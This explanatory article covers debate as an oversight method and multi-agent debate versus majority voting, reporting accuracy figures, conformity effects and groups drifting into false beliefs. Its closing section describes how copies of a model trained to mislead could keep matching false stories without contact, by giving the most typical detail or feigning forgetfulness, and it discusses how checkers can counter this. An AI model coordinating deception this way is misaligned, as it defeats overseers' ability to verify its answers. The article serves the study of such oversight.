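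The protocol may reject a correct argument if the argument is unstable. But an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are a natural example of unstable arguments, because one wrong step can make them fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such steps with a proof checker like Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

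The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single debate can still reach the wrong answer. It also assumes that the final human judgement is right. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three additional authors found and corrected the error. The theorem is about idealised debaters, and it is not yet known how closely language models trained under these rules would match them.

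### Does discussion beat a vote?

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a more common arrangement, in which several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. There are no opposing sides and no judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported early success with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. One problem asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed at the number of rubies and got 225, while another correctly got 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and then to 595.

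On arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but each is uncertain by about 4 points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. The comparison also gives debate an advantage, because its copies answered each question several times. Du and colleagues found cases where every copy was wrong at first and the group later reached the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

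Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. They tried three ways of organising the debate, each with two, three and five rounds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |

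Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of discussion. Suppose a copy's belief in each answer is a number of votes in its head, with a votes for the right answer out of s in total. Its chance of giving the right answer is then p = a/s. It reads n answers from other copies and adds one vote for each. If the other copies are also right with probability p on average, about np of the new votes will be for the right answer, and the copy's expected chance of being right becomes

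(a + np) / (s + n) = (ps + np) / (s + n) = p

On average, discussion doesn't change how accurate each copy is, but it can make the final vote less accurate by making the copies' answers more alike. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without changing how often each is right, the final vote is right only 60% of the time.

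This model leaves out a copy's ability to check the reasoning it reads, which is the main reason for having a discussion. If correct reasoning persuades copies more often than faulty reasoning does, their accuracy will rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions.

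Discussion can also do worse than the model predicts. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, and a vote was right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, the group was right only 67% of the time. A five-copy vote could hardly have fallen that far if the copies' average accuracy had stayed at 81%, so the discussion must have made individual copies less accurate.

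When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, debate easily beat voting, averaging more than 82% for Qwen. Without the answer key, they had copies keep or adopt the majority's answer. This raised debate's average to between 74% and 76%, still slightly below a plain vote.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare a debate among three copies over three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four tests. It was not detectably better than the vote on any test, and was 2.3 points worse on one. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies. Most corrections came in the first exchange, so later rounds added little.

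Copies often adopt the most common answer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did so in up to 85.5% of cases. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy correct its own work, and was no more accurate. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) found that debate improved accuracy slightly but produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection without debate. Over twelve rounds, the effective number of independent voters fell. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among copies that never communicated.

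Discussion can be clearly better than voting when most copies overlook the same thing. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) had models look for errors in tables of data. One agent had an F1 score of 0.191 (on a scale from 0 to 1), a vote over five samples scored 0.176, and a debate that included a critic scored 0.465. The vote did badly because it discarded findings that only one sample had reported. In a discussion, the other participants could check such a finding instead of outvoting it.

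It may be enough to check only the points where the copies disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) merge the copies' solutions into a tree that branches wherever their reasoning diverges. Another model, trained not to favour the more popular branch, then compares the next few steps on each side. With small models, this method was about 3.2 points more accurate on average than a majority vote. On grade-school problems where the majority was wrong but at least one copy was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. The method can't catch a mistake that all the copies make, because the tree doesn't branch there.

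### Groups that talk themselves into false beliefs

Discussion is neutral on average in Choi and colleagues' model, but often not in the eight language models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, that Dhayalkar (2026) tested in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. In each trial, Dhayalkar gave a model a chat history in which it seemed to have already stated a probability that a claim was true. The model then received another agent's probability and gave a new one of its own. The claims included popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

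After these exchanges, the smallest model's confidence rose by an average of 0.23 for true claims and 0.25 for false ones, so it was agreeing regardless of the evidence. A shift like this builds up over many exchanges. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measurements, groups built from four of the eight models came to believe the false claims. For the two smallest models, the outcome was the same whether the group's average belief started at 0.3 or 0.7.

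Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 copies for eight rounds. On false claims, the average final belief was 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Changing which copies could communicate shifted the result by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

The study shows that a group's confidence can come from the model's tendency to agree rather than from evidence. But the real groups discussed only two false claims, and the agents exchanged probabilities without giving reasons, so the study doesn't show what larger models would do after reading one another's arguments.

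### False answers that match without any contact

Copies of a model can supply the same false details without ever communicating, whereas human suspects have to meet to agree on a story. This can happen if the model has learned a detailed misconception, as with the octahedron, or if training has given it a tendency to mislead people about some subject.

Copies may give matching details even about things that training never covered. Two people who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. Copies of one model can coordinate this way more easily, since they have the same sense of what is obvious. To keep its copies' stories consistent, a model could always give the most typical detail or say that it doesn't remember. Either reply is easy for another copy to repeat, and an honest model that lacks the information might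 also say that it doesn't remember.

Tan and colleagues found that the errors a model repeats in every sample are often specific to that model, so questioning a different model gives some protection against them. Evidence from outside the models is better, and follow-up questions can produce details to look up. If every copy names the same three novelists for the 1987 shortlist, checking the prize's own records can still reveal that every copy is wrong.
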